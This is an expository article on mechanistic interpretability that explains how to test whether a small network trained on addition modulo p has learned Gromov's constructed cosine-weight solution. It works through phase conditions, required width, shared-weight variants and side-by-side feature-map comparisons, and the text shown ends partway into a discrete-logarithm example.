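# Comparing a trained network's features with constructed patterns to test whether it learned an exact computation

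## What the test compares, and the network it is applied to

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from an input to an answer, based on the numbers inside it. Researchers usually don't know beforehand what those numbers should look like, but for a few small tasks they can use a formula to write down a full set of weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) and prove, or nearly prove, that a network with these constructed weights solves the task. They can then train a network of the same shape on examples and check whether the trained weights have the same form.

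A network that answers correctly may compute the intended function, may have stored the answers to the examples it saw, or may do both, and the check helps tell which. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) gave random labels to 35 per cent of the training examples for an arithmetic task. Their network reproduced the random labels while still answering nearly every unseen example correctly. Nobody could have told from its accuracy alone which parts of the network stored labels and which computed the function.

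### The task and the network

The arithmetic task is addition modulo $p$, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and subtracts $p$ if the sum is $p$ or more. With $p = 7$, 5 plus 4 is 9, so the answer is 2. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a clock face, where five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are $p^2$ possible input pairs. For $p = 97$, a common choice, that is 9,409 pairs, few enough for a researcher to try every one.

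On this task, it can also be impossible to tell from the outputs whether a model has stored the answers or uses a rule. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) shows that a table with a separate entry for every pair can give output probabilities identical to those of a single rule shared by all pairs. The table has $p^2(p-1)$ independent numbers to set, and the rule has $p-1$. For $p = 97$, that is 903,264 for the table and 96 for the rule.

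The standard network for the test comes from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023). It takes a pair of numbers, each encoded as a one-hot input, which is a list of $p$ entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in the place that belongs to that number. When $p = 7$, for example, 5 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two lists are joined end to end. This encoding does not indicate that 5 lies between 4 and 6, or that 0 comes again after 6, so if the trained weights reflect that order, the network learned it from the training examples.

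Between input and output sits one layer of $N$ hidden units, where $N$ is the width of the network. Hidden unit $k$ has a weight $U_{km}$ for every possible first number $m$, a weight $V_{kn}$ for every possible second number $n$, and a weight $W_{qk}$ towards every possible answer $q$. A one-hot input simply picks out one weight from each list. The unit adds the two, squares the sum and passes the result on, so that, apart from constant scale factors, the network computes

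$$f_q(m,n)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} W_{qk}\,\bigl(U_{km}+V_{kn}\bigr)^2 .$$

$f_q(m,n)$ is the logit of answer $q$, which is the network's score for that answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. It has $3Np$ weights, or 145,500 at the sizes Doshi and colleagues use ($N = 500$, $p = 97$).

The squaring is the activation function, the only step other than addition and multiplication by weights. Squaring the sum produces the product $2U_{km}V_{kn}$, the only term that depends on both numbers. Without it, each logit would be the sum of a term that depends only on $m$ and a term that depends only on $n$, and no choice of weights would make the right answer's logit the highest for every pair. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a similar network for $p = 23$ with a different activation and then swapped the activation without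 retraining. The network kept its perfect accuracy with squaring but fell to 4.1 per cent with no activation function, about what guessing among 23 answers would give.

The researcher splits the pairs at random into training and test pairs, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to fit only the training pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for instance, trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs and keeps 7,527 for testing; Gromov trained on about half. Training often leads to grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. The network soon gets every training pair right but fails on the test pairs. Much later, and rather suddenly, it starts to get the test pairs right as well.

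Success on unseen pairs is good evidence that a network has not merely stored answers, since a stored table has no entry for a pair it does not contain. This evidence is weaker when both inputs share the same weights, as in the network of He and colleagues, because a network that has stored the answer to 3 + 5 then also has the answer to 5 + 3. At the memorising stage, their network got such mirror images right but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. Even perfect test accuracy does not show *how* the network arrives at the sum, so one also has to examine the network's internals.

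### What a stored table and a periodic solution look like

There are two useful ways to draw a unit. A weight pattern plots a hidden unit's weights against the number each belongs to, so that $U_{k0}, U_{k1}, \dots, U_{k,p-1}$ become $p$ points in a row, and likewise for $V$ and $W$. An activation map is a $p$ by $p$ picture of a hidden or output unit, with the first number down the side, the second along the top, and the unit's value for that pair in each cell. "Feature map" means either kind of drawing.

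An output unit's activation map is the easier one to read. The first map below shows what the rule requires of the output unit for answer 2 when $p = 7$. The second shows the same unit for a table that has stored 26 of the 49 pairs. A # marks a high logit, a dot marks a low one, and a question mark marks a pair missing from the table.

```
          rule                 stored table

     0 1 2 3 4 5 6            0 1 2 3 4 5 6
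 0   . . # . . . .        0   ? . # ? . . ?
 1   . # . . . . .        1   . ? . ? ? . .
 2   # . . . . . .        2   # ? . . ? ? .
 3   . . . . . . #        3   ? . . ? . ? ?
 4   . . . . . # .        4   . ? ? . ? # .
 5   . . . . # . .        5   ? . ? . ? ? .
 6   . . . # . . .        6   . ? . # ? . ?
```

The rule gives unbroken diagonals that wrap around from one edge of the picture to the other. The table gives four of the seven bright cells, and nothing constrains what a network does in the cells with question marks. A real network contains no literal table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a "distributed lookup table", in which the information about each stored pair is spread over many weights and can't be read from any single place.

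Weight patterns differ in a similar way. If a unit only helps to store particular pairs, nothing makes the weights for neighbouring numbers similar, and their plot is a jagged line. In a periodic solution, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave. Doshi and colleagues plot one hidden unit's weights for $p = 97$ before and after grokking, and the plot changes from jagged to wavy. Pearce and colleagues describe the same change for $p = 67$ in a network with 24 hidden units. The weights look like noise at first, but by the end each unit's weights cycle between high and low values several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66. Before squaring, each cell of a hidden unit's activation map is $U_{km}+V_{kn}$, so the unit's two input patterns determine the map. Two jagged patterns give an irregular plaid, and two waves give an evenly spaced grid of light and dark patches.

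Waves suit this task because a wave that repeats a whole number of times over the $p$ numbers has the same height at $j$ and at $j+p$. A network built from such waves therefore needs no separate step to reduce modulo $p$.

The two stages of training differ less sharply than they appear to in the pictures. Gromov reports that the periodic structure has not yet formed when the network has only fitted its training pairs, but his measure of periodicity rises slowly from the start of training.

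### Frequency, phase and the discrete Fourier transform

To say which wave a weight pattern contains, one needs two numbers besides its height. The frequency $k$ is how many times the wave repeats over the $p$ numbers, and the phase $\varphi$ is how far it is shifted. The wave is then $\cos(2\pi kj/p+\varphi)$ at the number $j$. For $p = 7$, frequency 2 and phase 0 this gives the list

1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22.

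Changing the phase to $4\pi/7$ shifts the list one place to the left, moving the 1 from the front to the end. Neither list looks much like a wave at first sight, so finding waves requires a method that doesn't rely on the eye.

The discrete Fourier transform is that method. It rewrites any list $x_0,\dots,x_{p-1}$ as a constant plus a sum of waves. For each frequency $k$ one multiplies the list, place by place, with a cosine and with a sine of that frequency and adds up the products:

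$$C_k=\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}x_j\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{p},\qquad S_k=\sum_{j=0}^{p-1}x_j\sin\frac{2\pi kj}{p}.$$

If the list contains a wave of frequency $k$, one or both of these sums is large; otherwise the products in each sum cancel. The strength of the frequency is $\frac{2}{p}\sqrt{C_k^2+S_k^2}$, and its phase is the angle whose cosine and sine are in proportion to $C_k$ and $-S_k$. For odd $p$, only the frequencies from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ are distinct, so a list of seven numbers has three frequencies. Their three strengths and three phases, together with the average, are also seven numbers, and the original list can be recovered from them.

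| List of seven weights | Average | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the same list, one place to the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.7, −0.8, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

The wave has all its strength at one frequency, and sliding it changes only the phase. The list with a single 1, which would belong to a unit that responds only to the number 0, has its strength spread evenly across the frequencies. The last row is an arbitrary jagged list that is strongest at frequency 2 by chance, which can easily happen with only seven numbers. With $p = 97$ there are 48 frequencies, so a single dominant one is much harder to attribute to chance. In He and colleagues' network for $p = 23$, which has 512 hidden units and 11 possible frequencies,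 every unit ended up with one large frequency, and together the units covered all 11.

### Gromov's claim, and the steps of the test

In Gromov's formula, each hidden unit's three weight patterns are waves of the same frequency, and the output wave's phase is the sum of the two input phases. He showed that a wide enough network with these weights adds modulo $p$. He then trained networks with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and found approximately the same waves and phases in the trained weights. He concluded that this established "complete interpretability" of what the network had learned.

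The formula comes with a derivation, so if the trained weights have the same form, the explanation of why the constructed weights work should carry over to the trained ones. However, the match is only approximate, and similar weights do not necessarily perform a similar computation. Later work has qualified the claim. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found nearly square waves where the formula has cosines, in networks whose activation function sets negative values to zero instead of squaring its input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two different algorithms that networks use for the same sums.

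Researchers still use this comparison. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 59 with letters standing for some of the numbers. They compared the values in its hidden units with the expression that follows from cosine weights and report a near-perfect match.

But a likeness can be there when the ability is not. Pearce and colleagues came across a small model that memorised its examples even though its weights were periodic. Swaroop trained networks with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and they scored 0.40 per cent on unseen pairs, yet their most periodic units obeyed the same relation between phases as those of a network that had learned to add. A convincing test therefore needs more than two pictures side by side. In order, the researcher has to:

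1. construct weights from a formula, and prove, or check on every pair, that they solve the task;
2. lay out the trained and the constructed feature maps in the same way, next to each other;
3. measure the match, for instance by how much of each unit's strength lies in one frequency and how nearly its phases add up;
4. intervene, by removing or replacing the matched parts, to see whether the answers depend on them;
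5. rule out rivals, meaning other constructions that would produce the same patterns by a different computation;
6. bound the error, by working out how far the trained network departs from the exact function and whether the margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong one, stays above zero for every pair.

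## Writing down weights that compute modular addition

Written out in full, Gromov's weights for hidden unit $k$ are

$$U_{km}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi km}{p}+a_k\Bigr),\qquad V_{kn}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi kn}{p}+b_k\Bigr),\qquad W_{qk}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi kq}{p}+c_k\Bigr).$$

The unit's number $k$ doubles as its frequency. A wave of frequency $k+p$ has the same heights at the whole numbers as one of frequency $k$, so the frequencies start again after $p$ units. A wider network therefore has more copies of the same waves, and the copies differ only in phase. For each unit one draws the two input phases $a_k$ and $b_k$ at random, anywhere on the circle, and then sets the output phase to

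$$c_k=a_k+b_k .$$

This is the phase condition. The base $p$ does not have to be prime.

### Why one wave survives

Take a single hidden unit and write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three angles in its weights, so that $A = 2\pi km/p + a_k$, and likewise for $B$ and $C$. With the identity $\cos X\cos Y=\tfrac12\cos(X-Y)+\tfrac12\cos(X+Y)$, the squared sum of its two input waves becomes

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

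The useful term is $\cos(A+B)$, because its angle contains $m+n$. Next the unit multiplies everything by its output weight $\cos C$. The constant 1 turns into $\cos C$, and the same identity splits each of the other four terms in two. That makes nine waves, and the phase condition fixes what phase is left in each:

| The wave depends on | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| $m+n-q$ | 1/2 | none |
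| $m+n+q$ | 1/2 | $2a_k+2b_k$ |
| $m-n-q$ | 1/2 | $-2b_k$ |
| $m-n+q$ | 1/2 | $2a_k$ |
| $2m-q$ | 1/4 | $a_k-b_k$ |
| $2m+q$ | 1/4 | $3a_k+b_k$ |
| $2n-q$ | 1/4 | $b_k-a_k$ |
| $2n+q$ | 1/4 | $a_k+3b_k$ |
| $q$ | 1 | $a_k+b_k$ |

(In Gromov's printed expansion, the waves in $2n$ carry the first input's phase. This looks like a slip and does not affect his argument.)

Now add up all $N$ units. The wave in $m+n-q$ has no phase left, so together the units contribute

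$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+n-q)}{p}.$$

If $q$ is the right answer, $m+n-q$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine is 1 and the sum is $N/2$. If $q$ is wrong, the angles are spaced evenly around the circle as $k$ runs from 1 to $p$, so their cosines add up to zero. The other eight waves have phases that vary at random from unit to unit, so their contributions mostly cancel.

The phase condition determines which operation the network computes. If every input and output wave keeps its frequency and only the rule for the output phase changes, to $c_k=a_k-b_k$, then the wave in $m-n-q$ is the one without a leftover phase, and the network subtracts. With $c_k=2a_k$, the wave in $2m-q$ survives, and the network doubles the first number and ignores the second. A researcher who finds clean single-frequency waves in a trained network therefore still needs to check the phases to know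 which operation it computes.

### How wide the network has to be

With random phases, the unwanted waves never cancel completely. Adding $N$ waves with random phases is like taking $N$ steps in random directions, which on average ends about $\sqrt N$ steps from the start.

The table of waves makes this precise. A wave of height $h$ and random phase has variance $h^2/2$. The eight unwanted waves comprise one of height 1, three of height 1/2 and four of height 1/4, so each unit adds a variance of

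$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+3\cdot\tfrac14+4\cdot\tfrac1{16}\bigr)=1 .$$

The noise in a logit therefore has variance $N$ and a typical size of $\sqrt N$, against a signal of $N/2$. At $N=500$, the noise is about 22 and the signal is 250. The noise is slightly larger, about 23, on the right answer's logit, because the waves in $2m-q$ and $2n-q$ coincide there and always reinforce each other. For $p=97$ there is another small error because 500 is not a multiple of 97. The surviving wave does not vanish exactly on the wrong answers, but it contributes at most about 6.

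A prediction depends on the difference between two logits, whose combined noise is about 32 at this width. The gap of 250 is nearly eight times that noise, so a random draw of phases will practically never give a wrong answer the largest logit for any of the 9,409 pairs. At $N=97$ the ratio is only 3.4. For each pair, the right answer's logit must exceed those of 96 wrong answers, which makes over 900,000 comparisons, and some of them will probably fail. The ratio grows as $\sqrt N$ and reaches 5 at a little over 200 units.

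Gromov's experiments agree with this. When he put the constructed weights into real networks of different widths, accuracy rose with width until it reached 100 per cent. Trained networks reach 100 per cent at smaller widths. Gromov's explanation is that the optimiser can tune individual phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they do with random phases. So we should not expect a trained network's phases to look like independent random draws, even when they obey the phase condition.

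One can also choose the phases by hand so that the cancellation is exact. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives an explicit construction with eight hidden units per frequency, $8p$ in all, and notes that $4p$ are enough for odd $p$, because the frequencies above $(p-1)/2$ repeat the lower ones. As a simpler example, each frequency could have six units whose first phases $a$ are 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, with $b=4a$. The leftover phases in the table are then $10a$, $-8a$, $2a$, $-3a$, $7a$, $3a$, $13a$ and $5a$. None of these multipliers is divisible by 6, so in every case the six waves are spread evenly and add up to zero.

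For $p=7$ there are three frequencies, so this network has 18 hidden units. For any pair of inputs, the correct answer's logit is exactly 9 and the other six logits are exactly −1.5. For $p=97$, the same construction uses 288 hidden units.

This network therefore has several sets of constructed weights, all built from cosines and all obeying the phase condition. The random-phase version is the more natural reference for a trained network, because nothing in ordinary training makes the phases fall into sets of six or eight. Since the exact versions also use cosines and squaring, the error in Gromov's formula must come from drawing the phases at random.

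### Activations other than squaring

Most networks use an activation other than squaring, most commonly ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Gromov reports that the same constructed weights also work with ReLU, but need a greater width to reach 100 per cent accuracy. With GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, they reach it only at a very large width. He had no proof of these results and offered measured accuracy curves as evidence.

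*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a proof for ReLU networks with cosine weights, random input phases and the same phase condition. For any pair of inputs, the probability of the right prediction tends to 1 as the network gets wider. Each unit contributes between −2 and 2 to a logit, so the average over many units settles close to its expected value. The proof then has to show that this expected value is highest for the right answer.

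The expected value is not hard to find. He and colleagues point out that ReLU is half the input plus half its absolute value. The first half cannot combine the two numbers, and spread-out phases cancel it. The absolute value does combine them, and for a unit of frequency $k$ the average works out as

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+n-q)}{p}\approx 0.135\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+n-q)}{p}.$$

This is the same surviving wave as before, with a height of 0.135 instead of 0.5. The noise shrinks less than the signal, to about half its former size, so a ReLU network needs roughly three times as many units as a squaring one to reach the same ratio of gap to noise. This agrees in direction with Gromov's curves.

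ReLU networks also have a deterministic construction. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) describes an explicit one for two inputs with $36p$ hidden units, or 3,492 for $p=97$. It builds each curve it needs from straight segments, using several units per curve. Its individual units have a different role from those in Gromov's construction, although both networks compute the same sum.

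### When both inputs share one weight pattern

All this assumes that the two inputs have separate weights. In the network of He and colleagues, the inputs share weights, so $V=U$ and $b_k=a_k$. The phase condition then makes the output phase twice the input phase, $c_k=2a_k$.

In the table of waves, the leftover phases $a_k-b_k$ and $b_k-a_k$ are now zero for the waves that depend on $2m-q$ and $2n-q$. These two waves remain alongside the one in $m+n-q$, each at half its height, and no choice of phases can remove them. One peaks where $q$ is $2m$ and the other where $q$ is $2n$.

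He and colleagues work out the exact output for an idealised network of this kind. It has equally many units at every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$, units of equal strength, and phases whose doubles and quadruples cancel within each frequency. Apart from a common scale factor, the logit of answer $q$ is

$$-1+\frac p2\,[\,q=m+n\,]+\frac p4\,[\,q=2m\,]+\frac p4\,[\,q=2n\,],$$

where a square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo $p$ and as 0 otherwise. The $-1$ comes from leaving out frequency 0: over the frequencies 1 to $(p-1)/2$, the cosines at a wrong answer add up to $-\tfrac12$ instead of zero.

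For $p=23$ and the inputs 3 and 5, the scores are:

| Answer | Why | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 + 5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 4.75 |
| the other twenty | | −1 |

The network still gets the sum right, with a margin of 5.75. Without the false peaks, the margin would be 11.5, so sharing the weights halves the margin at a given width. When the two inputs are equal, the three peaks fall on the same answer, which then scores 22.

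He and colleagues plot the logits for first input 0 and find the false peaks where the formula predicts them. For the pair 0 and 5, the brightest cell is at answer 5, with fainter peaks at answers 0 and 10.

The false peaks have a simple cause. In this network the sum of a unit's two input weights can be written as a product,

$$\cos A+\cos B=2\cos\frac{\pi k(m-n)}{p}\,\cos\frac{A+B}{2},$$

and the first factor depends only on the frequency and on the difference between the inputs. It is the same for every unit of that frequency, whatever its phase. With inputs 3 and 5 and $p=23$, the square of this factor is 0.98 at frequency 11 and 0.005 at frequency 6. The units of frequency 6 are almost silent on this pair, and adding more of them would hardly help. The network has to rely on its other frequencies.

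He and colleagues tested how much this matters by building networks of 128 units from the formula and restricting which frequencies they could use. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to the right answer and about 3.1 when it assigns equal probability to all 23 answers. The average loss was 1.64 with a single frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all eleven. In principle, one frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin, because the cosine at frequency 1 is 1 at the right answer and 0.96 at the answers next to it.

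In a second experiment they kept all the frequencies and drew the phases from only part of the circle. The results look odd at first, because the loss does not fall steadily as the phases spread out. What has to cancel, however, is mainly the waves with doubled phases. If the phases fill the range from 0 to $L$ evenly, a fraction $|\sin L|/L$ of a doubled-phase wave remains. The losses follow that fraction exactly in order:

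| Range of phases | Fraction of the doubled-phase wave left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.23 | 0.002 |
| 0 to 1.6π | 0.19 | 0.00000035 |
| 0 to 1.2π | 0.16 | 0.0000000012 |
| 0 to 2π | 0 | below 0.00000000000001 |

With the narrowest range, the network does worse than assigning equal probability to every answer, even though it has perfect cosines at every frequency and every unit obeys the phase condition. A network can have both properties in every unit and still fail to add, because the cancellation depends on how the phases are distributed across units. Comparing a trained network with the formula therefore requires checking that distribution as well as the individual units.

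Sharing the weights also limits which $p$ the formula can handle. He et al. take $p$ to be an odd prime for convenience, but the formula fails on some inputs when $p$ is even. With $p=24$ and the inputs 3 and 15, the right answer is 18. The two false peaks, at twice each input, both land on 6, because 30 is 6 modulo 24. Together they are exactly as high as the true peak, so the network's outputs for 6 and 18 are tied. The same happens for every pair of inputs that are 12 apart. Gromov's version, which uses separate patterns, does not have this problem.

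The constructed weights must therefore match the trained network's architecture, including whether its inputs share weights. Someone comparing a shared-pattern network with Gromov's formula would mistake the peaks at $2m$ and $2n$ for flaws left by training, although even the best weights of this form have them. In a network with separate patterns, the phases can suppress these peaks, so tall ones would be a real departure from the formula.

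### Other sums

The derivation never uses the fact that the inputs are the plain numbers $m$ and $n$. It uses only the angles, so one can put any function of each number in its place. Gromov obtains weights for every task of the form $f_1(m)+f_2(n)$ modulo $p$ by setting

$$U_{km}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k\,f_1(m)}{p}+a_k\Bigr),\qquad V_{kn}=\cos\!\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k\,f_2(n)}{p}+b_k\Bigr)$$

and leaving the output weights as they were. His example is $m^2+n^2$, on which both the constructed and the trained network reach 100 per cent.

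The weights for such a task need not look like waves. For $p=7$ the squares of 0 to 6 are 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1. A unit of frequency 1 and phase 0 then has the input weights

1, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62.

The weights in this list form a clean cosine when plotted against $m^2$ instead of $m$. In their original order, they don't look like a single wave, and their discrete Fourier transform has strengths of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.33 at the three frequencies. A researcher would therefore see the periodic pattern only if they already had the right formula in mind or tried many orderings. This kind of reordering also works for multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula.

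Applying a function to the sum changes only the output weights. If the task is $F(f_1(m)+f_2(n))$ and $F$ is invertible, so that no two sums give the same result, then answer $q$ should get the output weight that the sum $F^{-1}(q)$ would have had. For example, cubing is invertible modulo 23, so a network to compute $(m+n)^3$ modulo 23 can keep the input weights for addition and use the wave's height at the cube root of $q$ as its output weight for $q$. Squaring is not invertible, so this method fails for some answers.

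*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of many terms with coefficients, $c_1n_1+\dots+c_Sn_S$. Each of the $S$ inputs has its own weight pattern, and the output phase is the sum of all $S$ input phases. The activation raises its input to the power $S$ instead of squaring it, which produces a term that multiplies all $S$ waves together. The coefficients change the frequencies. For $2m+n$, a unit whose output wave has frequency $k$ needs frequency $2k$ in its first input pattern and $k$ in its second. The rule that a hidden unit's three patterns share one frequency is therefore specific to plain addition, and a network trained on $2m+n$ would have to break it to match the formula.

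*Grokking Modular Polynomials* put the constructed weights into networks for $p=23$, measured accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen examples and took the best of ten random draws for each setting. The width needed for good accuracy rose exponentially with the number of terms. This is because raising a sum of $S$ waves to the power $S$ produces a number of unwanted waves that grows exponentially with $S$, and only a larger $N$ can average them away.

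The noise estimate from the two-term case gives an idea of the rate. The surviving wave has height $S!/2^S$, which is 0.5 for two terms, 0.75 for three and 1.5 for four, but the noise grows much faster. To keep the same ratio of gap to noise, each added term multiplies the width by between six and seven, at least up to five terms:

| Terms in the sum | Height of the surviving wave | Width for the same ratio |
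|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.75 | about 1,900 |
| 4 | 1.5 | about 12,000 |
| 5 | 3.75 | about 81,000 |

These widths apply to random phases. As with two terms, an optimiser that tunes the phases can use fewer units. For example, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* trained a network of 5,000 units to add four numbers modulo 11, and the network learned periodic weights.

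## Laying trained and constructed patterns side by side

The simplest comparison of two networks, subtracting their weights one hidden unit at a time, fails even when both networks come from Gromov's formula. If a researcher draws the random phases twice, hidden unit 7 gets a wave of frequency 7 both times, but the second wave is shifted against the first by a random amount. The correlation between the two waves is the cosine of that shift, which is zero on average. Both networks still add correctly, so this difference in their weights has nothing to do with addition. The researcher has to remove several such differences before comparing any pictures.

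### Differences that mean nothing

Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but leaves every logit the same, because the output is a sum over those units. Doshi and colleagues build this arbitrary order into the formula by assigning the frequencies to the units in random order.

The scale of a unit's weights is arbitrary too. Doubling all its input weights quadruples its squared response, and dividing its output weights by four cancels the change. Reversing the sign of all its input weights has no effect, because squaring removes the sign. For a wave, this reversal shifts both input phases by 180 degrees and their sum by 360 degrees, so the phase condition still holds. In a ReLU network, the reversal does matter, because the unit then responds to exactly the pairs for which it used to output zero. When the two inputs have separate weights, adding a constant to all of a unit's $U$ weights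 and subtracting it from all its $V$ weights also has no effect, so the average height of a single input pattern is arbitrary.

Other changes affect the logits slightly but still fit the formula. One is the choice of frequency. For $p=97$, a wave of frequency 90 and phase $\varphi$ has the same heights as one of frequency 7 and phase $-\varphi$, so only 48 nonzero frequencies are distinct. At $N=500$ the formula gives each of them ten or eleven units. A trained network usually distributes its units less evenly, and differently in every run. He et al. found that the frequencies in a unit compete during training, and the one that comes to dominate is usually one that happened to start out strong, with its phases nearly aligned.

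The two input phases can take any values as long as the output phase shifts by the sum of their shifts. If $a_k$ increases by 40 degrees and $b_k$ by 10, then $c_k$ must increase by 50.

A match therefore means that each trained unit consists of waves of one frequency and obeys the phase condition. A trained unit need not resemble the constructed unit with the same number.

### Making the pictures comparable

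In *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, Liu (2023) reproduced Gromov's experiment and immediately noticed wavy bands in the weight matrices. He then took the discrete Fourier transform of the weights and sorted the units by the frequency of each unit's highest peak, which puts similar units next to each other.

One can also build a constructed partner for every trained unit. The partner takes its frequency and two input phases from the trained unit, and the phase condition then fixes its output phase. Apart from its height, which is free, the partner's output pattern is a prediction, because it was not fitted to the trained output weights.

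High frequencies need some care, because they look jagged when one joins the points with lines. The wave of frequency 2 for $p=7$ is the list 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22. If we plot each weight against $2j$ modulo 7 instead of $j$, the list becomes

1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22, 0.62,

which is one smooth wave. In the same way, one can plot every weight in a layer against its own angle, $2\pi kj/p$ plus the unit's phase, after scaling each unit to the same height. If all the units are clean waves, all the points fall on a single cosine curve. With 500 units and $p=97$, that puts 48,500 points from one input into one picture, and nobody has to choose which units to show.

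Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, plot a network's weights in a way that doesn't require sorting the hidden units. For every two input numbers, they multiply the two weights that a hidden unit gives them and add up the products over all the hidden units. This sum doesn't depend on the order of the units or on their signs. For squaring networks trained on addition modulo 61, the part of the resulting table that pairs first numbers with second numbers has stripes. Periodic weights produce such stripes because the product of two waves of the same frequency depends only on the sum and the difference of the two numbers. However, the table leaves out the output weights, so it cannot show whether the phase condition holds.

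Output units are easier. Output unit 6 stands for answer 6 in every network, so we can compare its activation maps directly.

### Gromov's pictures for p = 97

Gromov's main figure compares the patterns side by side in three columns, which show a network at the start of training, the same network after plain gradient descent, and a network with constructed weights. The top row shows the activation map of output unit 6, and the bottom row shows the map of one hidden unit before squaring. The hidden unit is number 6 or number 30, depending on the panel, which is fine because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary.

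Before training, the weights are random and the maps have no regular pattern. After training, the hidden unit's map is an evenly spaced grid, and the output unit's map has a bright diagonal where $m+n$ is 6 modulo 97. The constructed maps have the same grid and diagonal.

The middle row contains the Fourier image of the output map, meaning its discrete Fourier transform in both directions at once. Each cell of this image belongs to a wave with one frequency down the side of the map and another along the top. The brightness of the cell is the wave's strength. The waves that the formula produces fall in different places, depending on how they combine the two inputs:

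| The wave depends on | Its shape in the activation map | Its place in the Fourier image |
|---|---|---|
| $m+n$ | diagonal stripes | cells whose two frequencies are equal |
| $m-n$ | diagonal stripes the other way | cells whose two frequencies are opposite |
| $2m$ only | horizontal stripes | cells whose frequency along the top is 0 |
| $2n$ only | vertical stripes | cells whose frequency down the side is 0 |

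The trained network's image has one series of peaks, for $m+n=6$. The constructed network's image has the same series and also weak peaks for $2m=6$, $2n=6$ and $m-n=6$.

These extra peaks appear because the random phases cancel the unwanted waves only partly. At $N=500$ there are about ten units per frequency, so the unwanted waves add up to about $\sqrt{10}$ times the height of a single wave, while the useful waves add up to ten times that height. The peaks for $m-n$ should then be about 45 per cent as high as the main ones, and those for $2m$ and $2n$ about 22 per cent. Making the network four times as wide would halve both percentages.

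The two pictures differ, but the trained network comes closer to perfect addition. This fits Gromov's explanation that the optimiser tunes the phases. Anyone who scored the resemblance pixel by pixel would wrongly count the difference against the trained network.

### Fitted cosines over trained weights

He et al. compare the weights themselves with fitted cosines. For three of the 512 hidden units in their ReLU network for $p=23$, they plot the input and output weights against the number each weight belongs to and draw the fitted cosine over each plot. The curves lie almost exactly on the weights. A second picture shows the dominant frequencies of ten units as bright cells, with one row per unit and one column per Fourier component.

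A fitted cosine always follows the weights to some extent, because the researcher picks the best frequency, height and phase after seeing them. A useful baseline is how well a cosine fits pure noise. In a random list of $p$ numbers, the strongest of the $K=(p-1)/2$ frequencies accounts on average for a share $(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K)/K$ of the variance. This share is 61 per cent for $p=7$, 27 per cent for $p=23$ and 9 per cent for $p=97$. A near-perfect fit at $p=23$ is therefore strong evidence of a wave, but a decent-looking fit at $p=7$ is very weak evidence.

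The overlay tests whether the patterns are waves, but it doesn't test the phase condition, because the frequency, height and phase are all fitted. To test that condition, He and colleagues plot each unit's output phase against twice its input phase (the two inputs share weights in this network), and the points lie on the expected line. The overlay also doesn't show that the network learned to add, and they couldn't check this on unseen pairs because they trained this network on all 529.

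### When the order of the columns hides a match

Gromov's networks also learned to multiply modulo $p$, and he published their activation maps, but in 2023 he had no formula to compare them with. *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which he co-wrote, provided one in 2024 that depends on reordering the numbers.

Take $p=7$ and keep multiplying by 3, starting from 1. Modulo 7, this gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. The number 3 is called a generator because its powers run through all the numbers from 1 to 6. The position of a number in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm:

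| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

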